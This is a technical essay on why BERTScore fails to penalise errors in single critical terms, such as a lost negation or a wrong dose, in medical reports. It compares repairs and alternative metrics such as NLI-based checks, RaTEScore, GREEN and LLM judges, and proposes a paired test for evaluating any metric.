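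Now take a correct paraphrase that keeps the critical term. Suppose that this term matches at .97 and the other tokens at .93 on average. The paraphrase outscores the near-copy if

*w* > .07 / (1.04 − *s*)

The critical term needs about 37 percent of the total weight when *s* is .85 and 78 percent when *s* is .95. In a 40-token text where all tokens are weighted equally, it has 2.5 percent.

### Weighting by rarity

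The BERTScore software already includes idf weighting. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on AI agents that check other systems for compliance and ethics, makes the usual argument that idf emphasises rare or domain-specific words, so the score should suit specialised text better.

That holds for some critical terms and fails badly for others. The table uses the plain idf formula with made-up counts for 100 references.

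| Token | References that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A rare drug name | 1 | 4.6 |
| "not", where negation is unusual | 2 | 3.9 |
| "left" | 50 | .69 |
| "no", in radiology reports | 95 | .05 |

In a radiology test set, idf weighting gives the drug name about 90 times the weight of "no". If the other 39 tokens in a report have an average weight of 1, the drug name's share of the total weight rises from 2.5 percent with equal weights to about 11 percent, and the share of "no" drops to about 0.1 percent. A lost negation would then lower the score almost entirely by changing the vectors of neighbouring words.

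The drug name gets its largest share of the weight when the surrounding text is boilerplate. If the other tokens each occur in about 82 of every 100 reports, they weigh .2 each, and the drug name's share reaches the required 37 percent. But the software weighs tokens rather than whole words, and it splits many drug names into fragments. A fragment that also occurs within other words weighs less than the whole name would.

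Idf weighting can also lower the score of a correct paraphrase. The software gives the highest weight to candidate tokens that occur in none of the references (4.6 for 100 references). In the precision sum, a wrong drug that no reference mentions and a harmless synonym that no reference uses both get this weight. A synonym that matches at .93 loses half as much as a wrong drug that matches at .86, but a free paraphrase may contain many synonyms and so lose more in total.

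Zhang and colleagues tested idf weighting in several ways, with mixed results. The table shows agreement with human judgments (correlation or tau), except for the paraphrases, where it shows AUC.

| Test | Without idf | With idf |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, German to English | .550 | .550 |
| Sentences, English to Finnish | .546 | .537 |
| Sentences, English to Turkish | .399 | .406 |
| Five systems, Turkish to English | .499 | .826 |
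| 10,000 artificial systems, Turkish to English | .760 | .453 |
| Image captions (recall) | .888 | .917 |
| Scrambled paraphrases (PAWS) | .685 | .693 |

Idf weighting raised the sentence-level tau in five of the 14 translation directions, lowered it in eight and left one unchanged, and no change exceeded .009. The Turkish system results conflict, so neither is good evidence. The clearest gain was on image captions, and Zhang and colleagues took this to suggest that people care more about content words there. They did not settle when idf is likely to help, but expected that to depend on the subject and the test data.

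None of these tests isolates critical terms. The closest is Koch and colleagues' test on negated news texts, where idf weighting made little difference.

### Weighting by a list of medical terms

A list of important words avoids the assumption that rare means important. Shor, Bi and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical BERTScore*, built one for speech recognition, where the candidate is an automatic transcript and the reference is what the speaker said. They wanted a metric for dictated colonoscopy reports that would treat "had complete c-section" as a worse rendering of "had complete resection" than "has complete resection". Their score is

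*k* × BERTScore(medical words) + (1 − *k*) × BERTScore(all words)

The medical words are all numbers and about 20,000 names of diseases, drugs, treatments and findings from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. If neither text contains a medical word, the score is ordinary BERTScore.

Shor and colleagues set and tested *k* using sentences from colonoscopy videos on YouTube, making two faulty transcripts of each. A general speech recogniser produced one. For the other, the researchers deleted a rare word or replaced it with something that sounds similar. For "Patient elects to go under Propofol sedation", one transcript has "selects" and the other replaces Propofol, an anaesthetic, with Prilosec, a heartburn drug. Eighteen clinicians judged 149 such sentences. For each sentence, five or six of them chose the less useful transcript or called the two equal. The researchers chose a *k*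 of .4, which worked best on half of the sentences, and tested it on the other half.

| Sentences tested | BERTScore agrees | Clinical BERTScore agrees |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the clinicians agreed | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| More than four-fifths agreed | 84.4% | 87.5% |

The weighting helped, but the test was very small. More than half of the clinicians agreed on 78 percent of the sentences, which leaves about 58 for the test half. The percentages fit an improvement from 39 to 44 correct answers out of 58, and from 27 to 28 out of 32 for the stricter group. On 103 everyday utterances, the medical weighting did no worse than BERTScore.

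The design also suits a weighting scheme. Both transcripts are near-copies of the reference, so the test only measures whether the metric penalizes the more serious of two small errors more heavily. It doesn't measure whether the metric scores a correct paraphrase above a near-copy with an error.

### What a list leaves out

The formula splits a fixed budget among the listed words. In a text of *n* words with *m* on the list, each listed word gets a share of

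*k*/*m* + (1 − *k*)/*n*

and every other word gets (1 − *k*)/*n*. With *k* at .4 and a single medical term among 40 words, that term has 41.5 percent of the weight, enough to put the paraphrase ahead if the wrong term matches at .85. With four medical terms, each has 11.5 percent, which is far too little. Shor and colleagues kept only sentences of 5 to 30 words, so their test gives little idea of how the method would work on a whole report.

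Weighting listed terms more heavily reduces the weight of all other words. A list of diseases, drugs, treatments and findings would presumably omit "no" and "not", so each word's share would fall by 40 percent, from 2.5 to 1.5 percent in a 40-word text. The medical part of the score could still respond a little, since adding "no" shifts the vector of the finding next to it. The test provides almost no evidence about this case, because its made-up errors only affected words of at least five letters, which excludes "no", "not" and "left".

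The list had gaps even in medical vocabulary. The transcripts had errors in 127 different words, 28 of which were missing from the list. Three of these were plainly medical, such as "colonoscope", while the other 25, including "surveillance" and "longitudinal", have both medical and everyday uses. One error turned "multiple feeding vessels" into "multiple seeding vessels". Because the list includes "vessel" but not "feeding", the metric underrated a change that clinicians noticed. Shor and colleagues suggest that later versions should account for words that modify a medical term.

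Adding every modifier, direction and negation to the list of critical terms would close these gaps, but each added word reduces the weight left for the others, so the score gradually approaches ordinary BERTScore as the list grows.

A list of critical terms can't help with word order either. In one case "1 to 2 cc" became "1 2 to cc", which contains all the right words. METEOR, which penalises matched words that are out of order, did better on this sort of error.

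### Encoders trained on the subject

Weighting a term more heavily does not change *s*, the similarity between the matched tokens. If an encoder's vectors for "systolic" and "diastolic" have a similarity of .98, a metric that put all its weight on that pair would still give a score of .98, only .02 below a perfect match. Lowering *s* requires different vectors, and the usual suggestion is to use an encoder trained on text from the relevant field.

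An encoder trained on specialised text covers more of the field's vocabulary and should be better at matching synonyms, but there is less reason to expect it to separate opposites. If it learns by filling in hidden words, it is trained to predict "systolic" and "diastolic" in the same gaps in cardiology notes, just as it would be with "hot" and "cold" in general text. Consistent with this, FinBERT did no better than ordinary BERT on changed numbers. Huang and colleagues propose instead to change how the tokenizer splits numbers and to build vector spaces that encode their size.

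Xu and colleagues used a different kind of training for radiology, a contrastive method that moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of other texts apart. They trained ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, on X-ray reports from three large collections, then used the trained model as the encoder for a version of BERTScore.

The new encoder was clearly better at finding related reports. In the test, each model ranked reports by their similarity to a query report, and a result counted as a hit if it shared a diagnosis with the query. On one test set, 60.3 percent of the new encoder's top five results were hits, compared with 46.6 percent for the original BERT from 2018. ModernBERT without the extra training scored 39.4 percent and a version trained on clinical text scored 38.6 percent, so neither a newer design nor medical text alone was enough to beat the original BERT.

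Compared with radiologists' counts of serious errors, the gain was smaller. These are Kendall's tau values, where a more negative number is better.

| Comparison | BERTScore | Radiology-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates pooled | −.027 | −.076 |
| Same patient, impressions only | −.225 | −.206 |
| Same patient, finding in the wrong place | −.068 | −.040 |

In the pooled comparison, the 95 percent interval for the new version (−.131 to −.017) excludes zero, while BERTScore's does not. But the two intervals overlap considerably, and a tau of −.076 means the new version picks the candidate with fewer serious errors about 54 times in 100, compared with 51 for BERTScore. GREEN did better, with a tau of −.183. The radiologists' test reports also come from the same three collections as the training text, which may favour the new encoder.

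The radiology training brought no visible benefit for candidates written for the same patient. Wrong locations and wrong severities are the errors that most often depend on one critical term. The new encoder had the best tau of any metric for severity, but it was only −.033, with an interval from −.223 to .160. The training made the encoder better at matching reports about the same disease, but there is no sign that it made the encoder better at distinguishing left from right.

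### Encoders trained to recognise contradictions

Training on natural language inference (NLI) looks like a more direct remedy. A model can't recognise contradictions well if it represents "The staff was nice" and "The staff was horrible" in the same way. Training adjusts the encoder's layers after each mistake, so its vectors should reflect the differences that create contradictions. The DeBERTa models that Zhang and colleagues recommend have had this training.

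The benefit of NLI training may not carry over to BERTScore's token matching, for two reasons. First, the encoder normally reads both sentences as a single input during NLI training, so each token's vector can depend on the other sentence, whereas BERTScore encodes the two texts separately. Second, an NLI model has a classifier on top of the encoder, which can pick out a small difference that barely affects cosine similarity. For example, if two opposites have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), a classifier that reads only the last entry separates them perfectly, but their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about .98.

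When Zhang and colleagues saw NLI training improve BERTScore's agreement with human ratings, the data covered translation errors in general.

*TRUE* (2022) provides a more relevant test, using 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a text was factually consistent with a source. Over nine of the datasets, BERTScore's precision had an average AUC of .701 with RoBERTa-large and .714 with the DeBERTa model trained on NLI. DeBERTa is also the larger model, so NLI training may not account for all of the .013 gain.

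The recommended encoder falls short on some individual datasets. The table compares the encoder with a count of shared words and with a large language model trained on NLI and used directly as a classifier.

| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore, NLI-trained encoder | NLI classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS (scrambled paraphrases) | .511 | .775 | .864 |
| VitaminC (edited facts) | .614 | .625 | .883 |
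| BEGIN (replies in conversation) | .864 | .879 | .826 |
| Average of nine datasets | .638 | .714 | .815 |

The most informative result is on VitaminC, which the nine-dataset average excludes. VitaminC uses Wikipedia sentences from before and after a factual edit, and annotators wrote claims that one version supports and the other refutes. The supporting and refuting texts can therefore be nearly identical apart from the edited fact. On this dataset, BERTScore with the NLI-trained encoder was barely better than counting words. It did best on BEGIN, where it beat the classifier, but unfaithful replies in BEGIN also share fewer words with their source.

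The classifier's advantage comes partly from its size (11 billion parameters), but a much smaller version still averaged .768. Chen and Eger's own tests led them to a similar view, that using NLI only through a metric's embeddings is inadequate. They point to MoverScore, whose encoder has NLI training but which did worse than BERTScore in their test. MoverScore also uses a smaller encoder and a different matching rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of NLI.

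NLI training may not teach much about negation. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (2021) describes a BERT model with extra training on negation. It beat ordinary BERT on negated examples from a small NLI dataset, but was only slightly ahead on two large ones, SNLI and MNLI. The paper conjectures that so much NLI training made the model forget what it had learned about negation. Alternatively, ordinary BERT may have caught up because it saw so many examples, which would suggest that NLI training on large datasets does teach negation.

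### A choice made for systolic and diastolic

Some researchers have adopted an NLI-trained encoder to protect critical terms. In *StethoLM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that answers questions about heart and lung recordings, and scored it with BERTScore using DeBERTa-large. They say NLI training makes the metric suitable for distinctions such as "systolic murmur" against "diastolic murmur", but they don't test this.

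They did, however, report a second measure. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was clinically consistent with the reference, yes or no.

| System | BERTScore | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, no recording | 43.8 | 2.8% |
| LTU | 45.6 | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0 | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3N | 47.5 | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.5 | 21.2% |
| StethoLM | 71.8 | 47.8% |

BERTScore ranked the best system first. But it also put Gemma slightly ahead of Gemini, which was right far more often, and Qwen nearly ten points above Gemini, although the two were equally accurate. On a separate set of cough and flu recordings, StethoLM scored 61.5 on BERTScore to Qwen's 59.4, but GPT-5 accepted 23.2 percent of StethoLM's answers and 37.1 percent of Qwen's. StethoLM was trained on answers that a language model wrote in the same way as the references, so its lead on BERTScore probably comes partly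 from matching their style.

Wang and colleagues also used the metric as a training signal. They had the model write five answers to each question, then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest BERTScore over the one with the lowest. Performance didn't improve. Such training can fail for many reasons, but this result is what one would expect if the metric often couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

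### Newer and larger encoders

Papers from 2026 mostly still use encoders from 2019 to 2021. *WILSON* (2026), a study of automatic descriptions of pathology slides, uses RoBERTa-large and reports scores between about .83 and .89. It advises readers not to dismiss differences of .01 or .02, which is reasonable, since they amount to .06 and .12 after rescaling. But RoBERTa-large gives even unrelated sentences about .83, the bottom of that range. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) uses the larger DeBERTa model with NLI training, which it calls the top performer, and adds separate NLI-based metrics to check facts.

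Some evidence suggests that newer models handle negation better, at least when they produce one vector for a whole sentence. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) took pairs of sentences that people had rated as equivalent and negated the first sentence of each pair. A model passed if it placed the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Recent embedding models generally did better than two older contextual encoders, and larger models usually did better than smaller ones.

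The same paper reports an adjustment that takes little compute and acts directly on the vectors. It learns a weight for each dimension of the embedding, so that the dimensions that reflect negation count for more in the similarity. This raised accuracy for every model, by 4.51 percent on average. In the example of (10, 1) and (10, −1), multiplying the last entry by five gives (10, 5) and (10, −5), which lowers the cosine similarity from .98 to .60.

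BERTScore could weight the dimensions of its token vectors in this way, but no published test seems to have tried it. Weights learned from negated sentences might not help detect wrong doses, and they would not remove the dilution.

### Which part of the problem each repair reaches

| Repair | Floor | Dilution | Similar vectors for different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | Yes, for readability only | No | No |
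| Idf weighting | No | For rare terms; worse for common ones such as "no" | No |
| Medical term list | No | For listed terms, in short texts | No |
| Encoder trained on the subject | Possibly | No | For synonyms; no sign of it for opposites |
| Encoder trained on NLI | Possibly | No | Slightly |

The loss from a wrong term is its weight times its mismatch, so improvements to the weighting and the encoder multiply each other. In a 40-token report with four medical terms, one of them wrong, Clinical BERTScore's weighting raises the wrong term's share from .025 to .115. Suppose a better encoder also lowers its match from .95 to .85, which is more than any of these studies has demonstrated. The loss would grow about fourteenfold, from .00125 to .017. The report with the wrong term would still score .983, higher than the correct paraphrase at about .935.

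## Which other checks catch such errors?

Suppose a reference chest X-ray report reads "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) and the candidate reads "pleural effusion". BERTScore gives credit for "pleural" and "effusion" however it weights its tokens. Other checks compare the two statements as wholes, or work out whether each text affirms or denies the finding. Most of them handle a short pair like this much better than BERTScore, but some do far worse when the same change is in a full report. The strongest language models tend to make the opposite mistake and penalise harmless rewording.

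### Training on negated sentences

NegBLEURT, a small metric that Anschütz and colleagues retrained on negated sentences, is the most direct fix. It adds a layer to BERT that turns the encoder's output into a quality score, so training can set how much a "no" lowers that score. The team built a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them paraphrases with a target score of 1 and half negations with a target of 0. Most of the negations came from Wikipedia claims and their refutations. The team added 9,264 human-rated translations to keep the model sensitive to other kinds of error, and trained on 80 percent of the combined data.

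The table shows how far the score fell for each change on DEMETR's scale, where 1 is the drop for a translation that is only a full stop. The BLEURT column is for a larger standard version.

| Change | BLEURT | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | .15 | .93 |
| Opposite word | .09 | .38 |
| Wrong name | .20 | .38 |
| Wrong number | .05 | .09 |
| Wrong gender | .10 | .02 |
| Misspelling | .06 | .28 |
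| All words shuffled | .46 | .05 |

NegBLEURT learned to detect negation, but a misspelling now lowers its score three times as much as a wrong number does, and shuffling all the words barely lowers it. The model's small size may explain some of this, since its vectors have 128 entries and standard BERT's have 768. NegBLEURT would probably give our pair a low score, but this needs checking because its training sentences look little like radiologists' shorthand.

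### Testing for contradiction

A natural language inference (NLI) model gives each pair of texts probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutrality. "Pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" contradict each other, however many words they share. Chen and Eger's metrics, which are built from these probabilities, beat most of the older metrics on negations, names and numbers. They were also the least sensitive to how the paraphrase was worded. On a version of one test with freer paraphrases, their accuracy fell by about two points, while other metrics lost up to 15.

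A whole report contains many statements, and some may agree while others conflict. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, split both reports into single findings and checked each finding against the whole of the other report. Their main judge was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each. Here the answers were "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed". The score estimates the number of discrepancies:

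E = Σ (contradicted + not addressed, for each candidate finding) + Σ (not addressed, for each reference finding)

Our pair adds about 1 to E because the reference contradicts the candidate's finding. The formula leaves contradictions out of the second sum to avoid counting the same error twice. Since E is a sum, the error adds the same amount whether the report has three findings or thirty, so it isn't diluted as it is in BERTScore. However, longer reports tend to have higher totals even when their quality is the same.

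The researchers also tested 19,513 sentences from chest X-ray reports, 8,723 of which contained an inserted error. On factual errors, Jev had an AUC of .968 and an open NLI model had .961. Jev flagged 91.9 percent of the sentences with a false negation but only 66.9 percent of those with the wrong name for a medical device.

The NLI model did less well on whole reports. Its totals had a tau of .34 with radiologists' error counts on 100 reports, compared with .57 for Jev. Counting the findings in both reports, without checking any, gave a tau of .29. Much of the NLI model's agreement could therefore come from report length.

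Double negatives remain difficult. Jev classified "There is no evidence to suggest the absence of a left pleural effusion" as contradicting a report of a left effusion, although the two agree. It made one other mistake on 131 hand-written test cases, after the researchers corrected four of them.

### Comparing medical terms by type

*RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) matches by similarity, as BERTScore does, but compares medical terms instead of tokens. One model finds the terms in a report and sorts them into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, and the negated forms "non-abnormality" and "non-disease". In our pair, "pleural effusion" is a non-abnormality in the reference and an abnormality in the candidate. A second model turns each term's name into a vector, giving synonyms such as "lung" and "pulmonary" similar vectors.

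Each term is then paired with the most similar name in the other text. If the types differ, the program multiplies the similarity by a penalty *p*, which the researchers fitted to human ratings. The score is a weighted average of these similarities, with weights *W* that depend on the types. The names in our pair are identical, so their similarity is 1 and the score is

(*W* × *p* × 1) / *W* = *p*

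If a report has nine other terms that match perfectly and all terms have equal weight, the score would be (9 + *p*) / 10. Even if the wrong term got no credit, the score would fall only to .90, though that is still a much larger drop than one wrong token usually causes in BERTScore.

The penalty covers only the difference between presence and absence. Swapping "left" and "right" doesn't change a term's type, so that error lowers the score only if the vectors differ enough. The method also depends on the model that finds the terms, because the penalty doesn't apply if that model misses the "no". The model's F1 was .571 on the researchers' test set.

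Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 847 report sentences twice, once keeping the meaning and once reversing it. RaTEScore scored the faithful version higher in 67.0 percent of cases, and BERTScore in 14.0 percent. This is close to the test a BERTScore user would want, but the exact figures need caution. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RadSEM*, repeated the comparison on 599 of the cases and got 62.4 percent for RaTEScore. For ROUGE-L, however, they counted 283 correct cases, although the original 11.7 percent implies only about 99 among all 847, so the two studies can't have scored the same texts in the same way. Huang, Yang and colleagues found that the public files leave out the original sentences, so later researchers may have had to reconstruct them.

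### Answering questions from the candidate

QAScore tests whether a reader could learn the right facts from the candidate. For each reference, Shi and colleagues had a language model extract the findings and their attributes, such as location, size and severity, using lists that radiologists had compiled. Templates turned these into about 100 multiple-choice questions per report. Another language model then answered the questions using only the candidate.

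The score combines two parts. One is accuracy on questions about findings in the reference, and the other falls as the candidate affirms more findings that the reference lacks:

negative part = exp(−λ × share of absent findings reported as present)

The constant λ sets how severe this penalty is, and QAScore is the harmonic mean of the two parts.

The direction of the error therefore matters. If the reference says "no pleural effusion" and the candidate reports one, a single negative question goes wrong. With 50 such questions and a λ of 5, the negative part falls from 1 to about .90. If the reference reports an effusion and the candidate denies it, every question about that effusion counts as wrong, including those about its size and side. Five lost questions out of 40 would lower the positive part to .875. (The counts and λ are made up for the example.)

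Shi and colleagues kept a question only if the answering model couldn't guess the answer without a report and could usually find it in the reference. This removes bad questions, but it may also hide the model's weaknesses. If the model misreads a double negative in the reference, the filter is likely to discard the question that would have exposed the problem. QAScore had the highest correlation with radiologists' error counts in its designers' comparison, but a correlation of .45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Their study didn't test single changed terms in isolation, so QAScore's accuracy on pairs like ours is unknown.

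### Language models that count errors

GREEN asks a language model to list the errors and the correct findings in a candidate. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had GPT-4 do this for 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, then trained a model with seven billion parameters on its answers. The model sorts errors into six categories, such as false findings, missing findings and wrong locations, and marks each as clinically significant or not. The score is

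GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Our pair on its own has no matched findings, so the score is 0. With nine correct findings and one false effusion, the score is 9/10, or .90. Insignificant errors don't affect the score.

The formula depends on the model's error counts, which are rough. GREEN's count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by 1.02 on average, while radiologists differed from each other by 0.83. When two radiologists preferred the same one of two candidates, GREEN agreed with them 62 percent of the time, but the 95 percent interval ran from 49 to 75 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected by chance. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, which it hadn't been trained on, its count was off by 5.3 errors, where the average was 9.2 errors.

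In tests by Yang and colleagues, GREEN did much better on single sentences than on whole reports. It scored the faithful version higher in 98.0 percent of 599 pairs of rewritten sentences. The researchers also made two reworded versions of each of 2,448 hospital reports, one of which changed one abnormal finding to a normal one. GREEN scored the accurate version higher only 54 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for RaTEScore. Ties counted as failures, so GREEN may often have given both versions the same score, but a tie would still not have revealed the error.

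RadSEM, the metric that Yang and colleagues propose, got 95.1 percent. It uses GPT-5 to split both reports into single findings and match them. Two statements can't match if they can't both be true, so "no effusion" earns no credit against "effusion". Ordinary code then computes the score, giving abnormal findings nine times as much weight as normal ones. The test suits RadSEM because the same team built the altered reports from single findings much like those the metric extracts.

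### Small models that score by impression

A simpler kind of LLM judge gives one overall score. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER*, Pearson, Adnan and Abdallah (2025) asked four open models with seven or eight billion parameters to rate the similarity of two reports out of 10. Some pairs were identical, and in others one report had a negation added or removed, such as "back muscle spasm" becoming "no back muscle spasm".

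| Model | Identical reports | One negation changed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 9.3 | 8.9 | 0.4 |
| BioMistral | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA 2 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.2 |

LLaMA 3.1 did best, but its score for the altered reports fell by only one point. BioMistral and LLaMA 2 scored identical reports lower than LLaMA 3.1 scored the altered ones, and both sometimes described differences that didn't exist.

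The models' failure may be worse than the table shows. LLaMA 3.1 also wrote the altered reports, and in two of the three printed examples it reversed two findings instead of one, which may have made the changes easier to detect. In one of these, it removed the spasm and dropped the "no" from "no corresponding level neural compromise", so the altered report describes nerve compression.

Pearson and colleagues then had LLaMA 3.1 decide, for each medical term that two reports share, whether both use it in the same sense. Their score is

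matched / (matched + 1.5 × mismatched + 2 × missing + 1 × surplus)

With nine matched terms and one negated term, the score is 9/10.5, or .86, almost the same as the 8.7 out of 10 that LLaMA 3.1 gave directly. On 115 real pairs of reports by junior and senior radiologists, this method gave the same whole-number score as an expert 67 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for LLaMA 3.1 alone and 57 percent for a simple count of shared words.

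### Stronger models and harmless rewording

Larger models rarely miss such errors. In the MedMeta study, three large models lowered their grades sharply when conclusions rested on reversed evidence. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on Li and colleagues' 400 altered reports, half with a harmful change and half with a harmless one. Each judge listed the differences between two reports and marked whether any was clinically significant. For metrics that give only a score, Lu and colleagues chose the cut-off that best balanced the two columns below.

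| Metric or judge | Harmful changes flagged | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| BERTScore | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Random guessing would average 50 percent in each column. BERTScore does far worse because it tends to score the harmful versions higher. The dataset exaggerates this tendency because it often uses shorter texts for the harmless changes.

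GPT-5.1 caught nearly every harmful change but also called most of the harmless ones significant. Part of this may come from the scoring rule, which, as published, gives credit on a harmless change only if the judge lists at least one insignificant difference. A judge that correctly found nothing to report might get no credit.

Lu and colleagues also tried splitting the job into two steps, first finding the differences and then judging each one. With this method, GPT-5.1 accepted 69.5 percent of the harmless changes and still flagged 95.0 percent of the harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse, accepting only 51.0 percent of the harmless changes. The best prompt for one model may therefore work poorly for another. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may be better at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

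Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) found the same trade-off in *FineRadScore*, where they had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus correct generated reports line by line. On one dataset, Claude 3 Opus rewrote 92 percent of the lines that radiologists had rewritten, compared with 87 percent for GPT-4. But it left only 73 percent of the correct lines unchanged, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4.

### A paired test for any metric

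None of these figures shows how a metric will behave on contracts, discharge letters or another hospital's reports. A team can find out in a day or two with its own texts:

1. Take about 100 references from the field, of the same length as the texts that the metric will score.
2. Write a harmless version of each, with the same meaning in different words.
3. Write a harmful version that copies the reference but changes one critical term.
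4. Ask someone who knows the field to check both versions.
5. Score both against the reference, and count how often the harmful version scores as high as the harmless one or higher.

The examples below are adapted from Li and colleagues' test pairs.

| Reference | Harmless version | Harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| No pleural effusion is seen | There is no definite pleural effusion | Pleural effusion is seen |
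| A 3-cm mass in the left lung | A 3-cm lesion in the left lung | An 8-cm mass in the left lung |
| Pulmonary edema has improved | There is less pulmonary edema than before | Pulmonary edema has worsened |

The harmless versions should differ from the reference about as much as real candidates do. Light edits make the test too easy, since Chen and Eger found that metrics fail more often when the paraphrase differs more from the reference. Both versions should also keep the full length of the text, because shortening one changes its score for reasons unrelated to meaning.

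The harmful changes need rules too. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) sets these rules for inserting errors: each sentence gets only one, it must be clinically plausible, and a change from "normal" to "unremarkable" doesn't count. The expert check in step 4 matters because the difference between harmful and harmless changes isn't always clear. Li and colleagues class the change from "a possible infiltrate is suggested" to "an infiltrate is likely present" as harmless, and some doctors would disagree.

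If the harmful version wins or ties in at least half of the pairs, the metric is no better than a coin toss, and nobody should use it as evidence that a text is accurate. A metric that fails on 10 percent of pairs may be good enough to compare two systems over thousands of texts, but not to approve individual discharge letters. The team should set its limit before running the test and count each kind of error separately, since a metric can have a low overall failure rate and still fail on every wrong dose. Even if the metric makes no errors, its true failure rate could be about 3 percent after a test on 100 pairs, or about 14 percent after a test on 20.

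A metric can rank the harmless version above the harmful one in every pair and still be useless with a fixed cut-off. Suppose the harmless and harmful versions of one text score .90 and .88, and those of another score .97 and .95. Any cut-off that accepts the first harmless version also accepts the second harmful one. Anyone who plans to use a cut-off should therefore count how many harmful versions pass it and how many harmless ones fail.

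That second count matters most for an LLM judge, because GPT-5.1 rejected so many harmless changes. An LLM judge also needs repeated runs, because its scores can vary. Huang, Yang and colleagues ran RadMatch, a metric that uses a language model to match findings, five times on 50 pairs of reports. With its default settings, only 10 percent of the pairs got the same score every time. Turning off random sampling raised this to 82 percent.

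### Where BERTScore is still useful

Even if BERTScore fails this test, a team can still use it to spot output that is off topic, empty or garbled. A candidate that scores no higher against its own reference than the custom baseline from mismatched pairs probably has little to do with the question, so it is worth reviewing. Texts that score higher still need a check for contradictions and for wrong numbers or names.

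BERTScore is also somewhat useful as a rough measure of overall quality. Radiologists rated 370 report paragraphs on a five-point scale, and BERTScore's tau with the ratings was .47, compared with .42 for Jev and .33 for the NLI model. People rating a whole paragraph reward completeness and similar content, which BERTScore measures fairly well, and one reversed finding may have little effect on their ratings.

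Even the off-topic check can fail on templated text. If reports on different patients score nearly as high against each other as against their own references, no minimum score will separate reports on the right patient from those on the wrong one.
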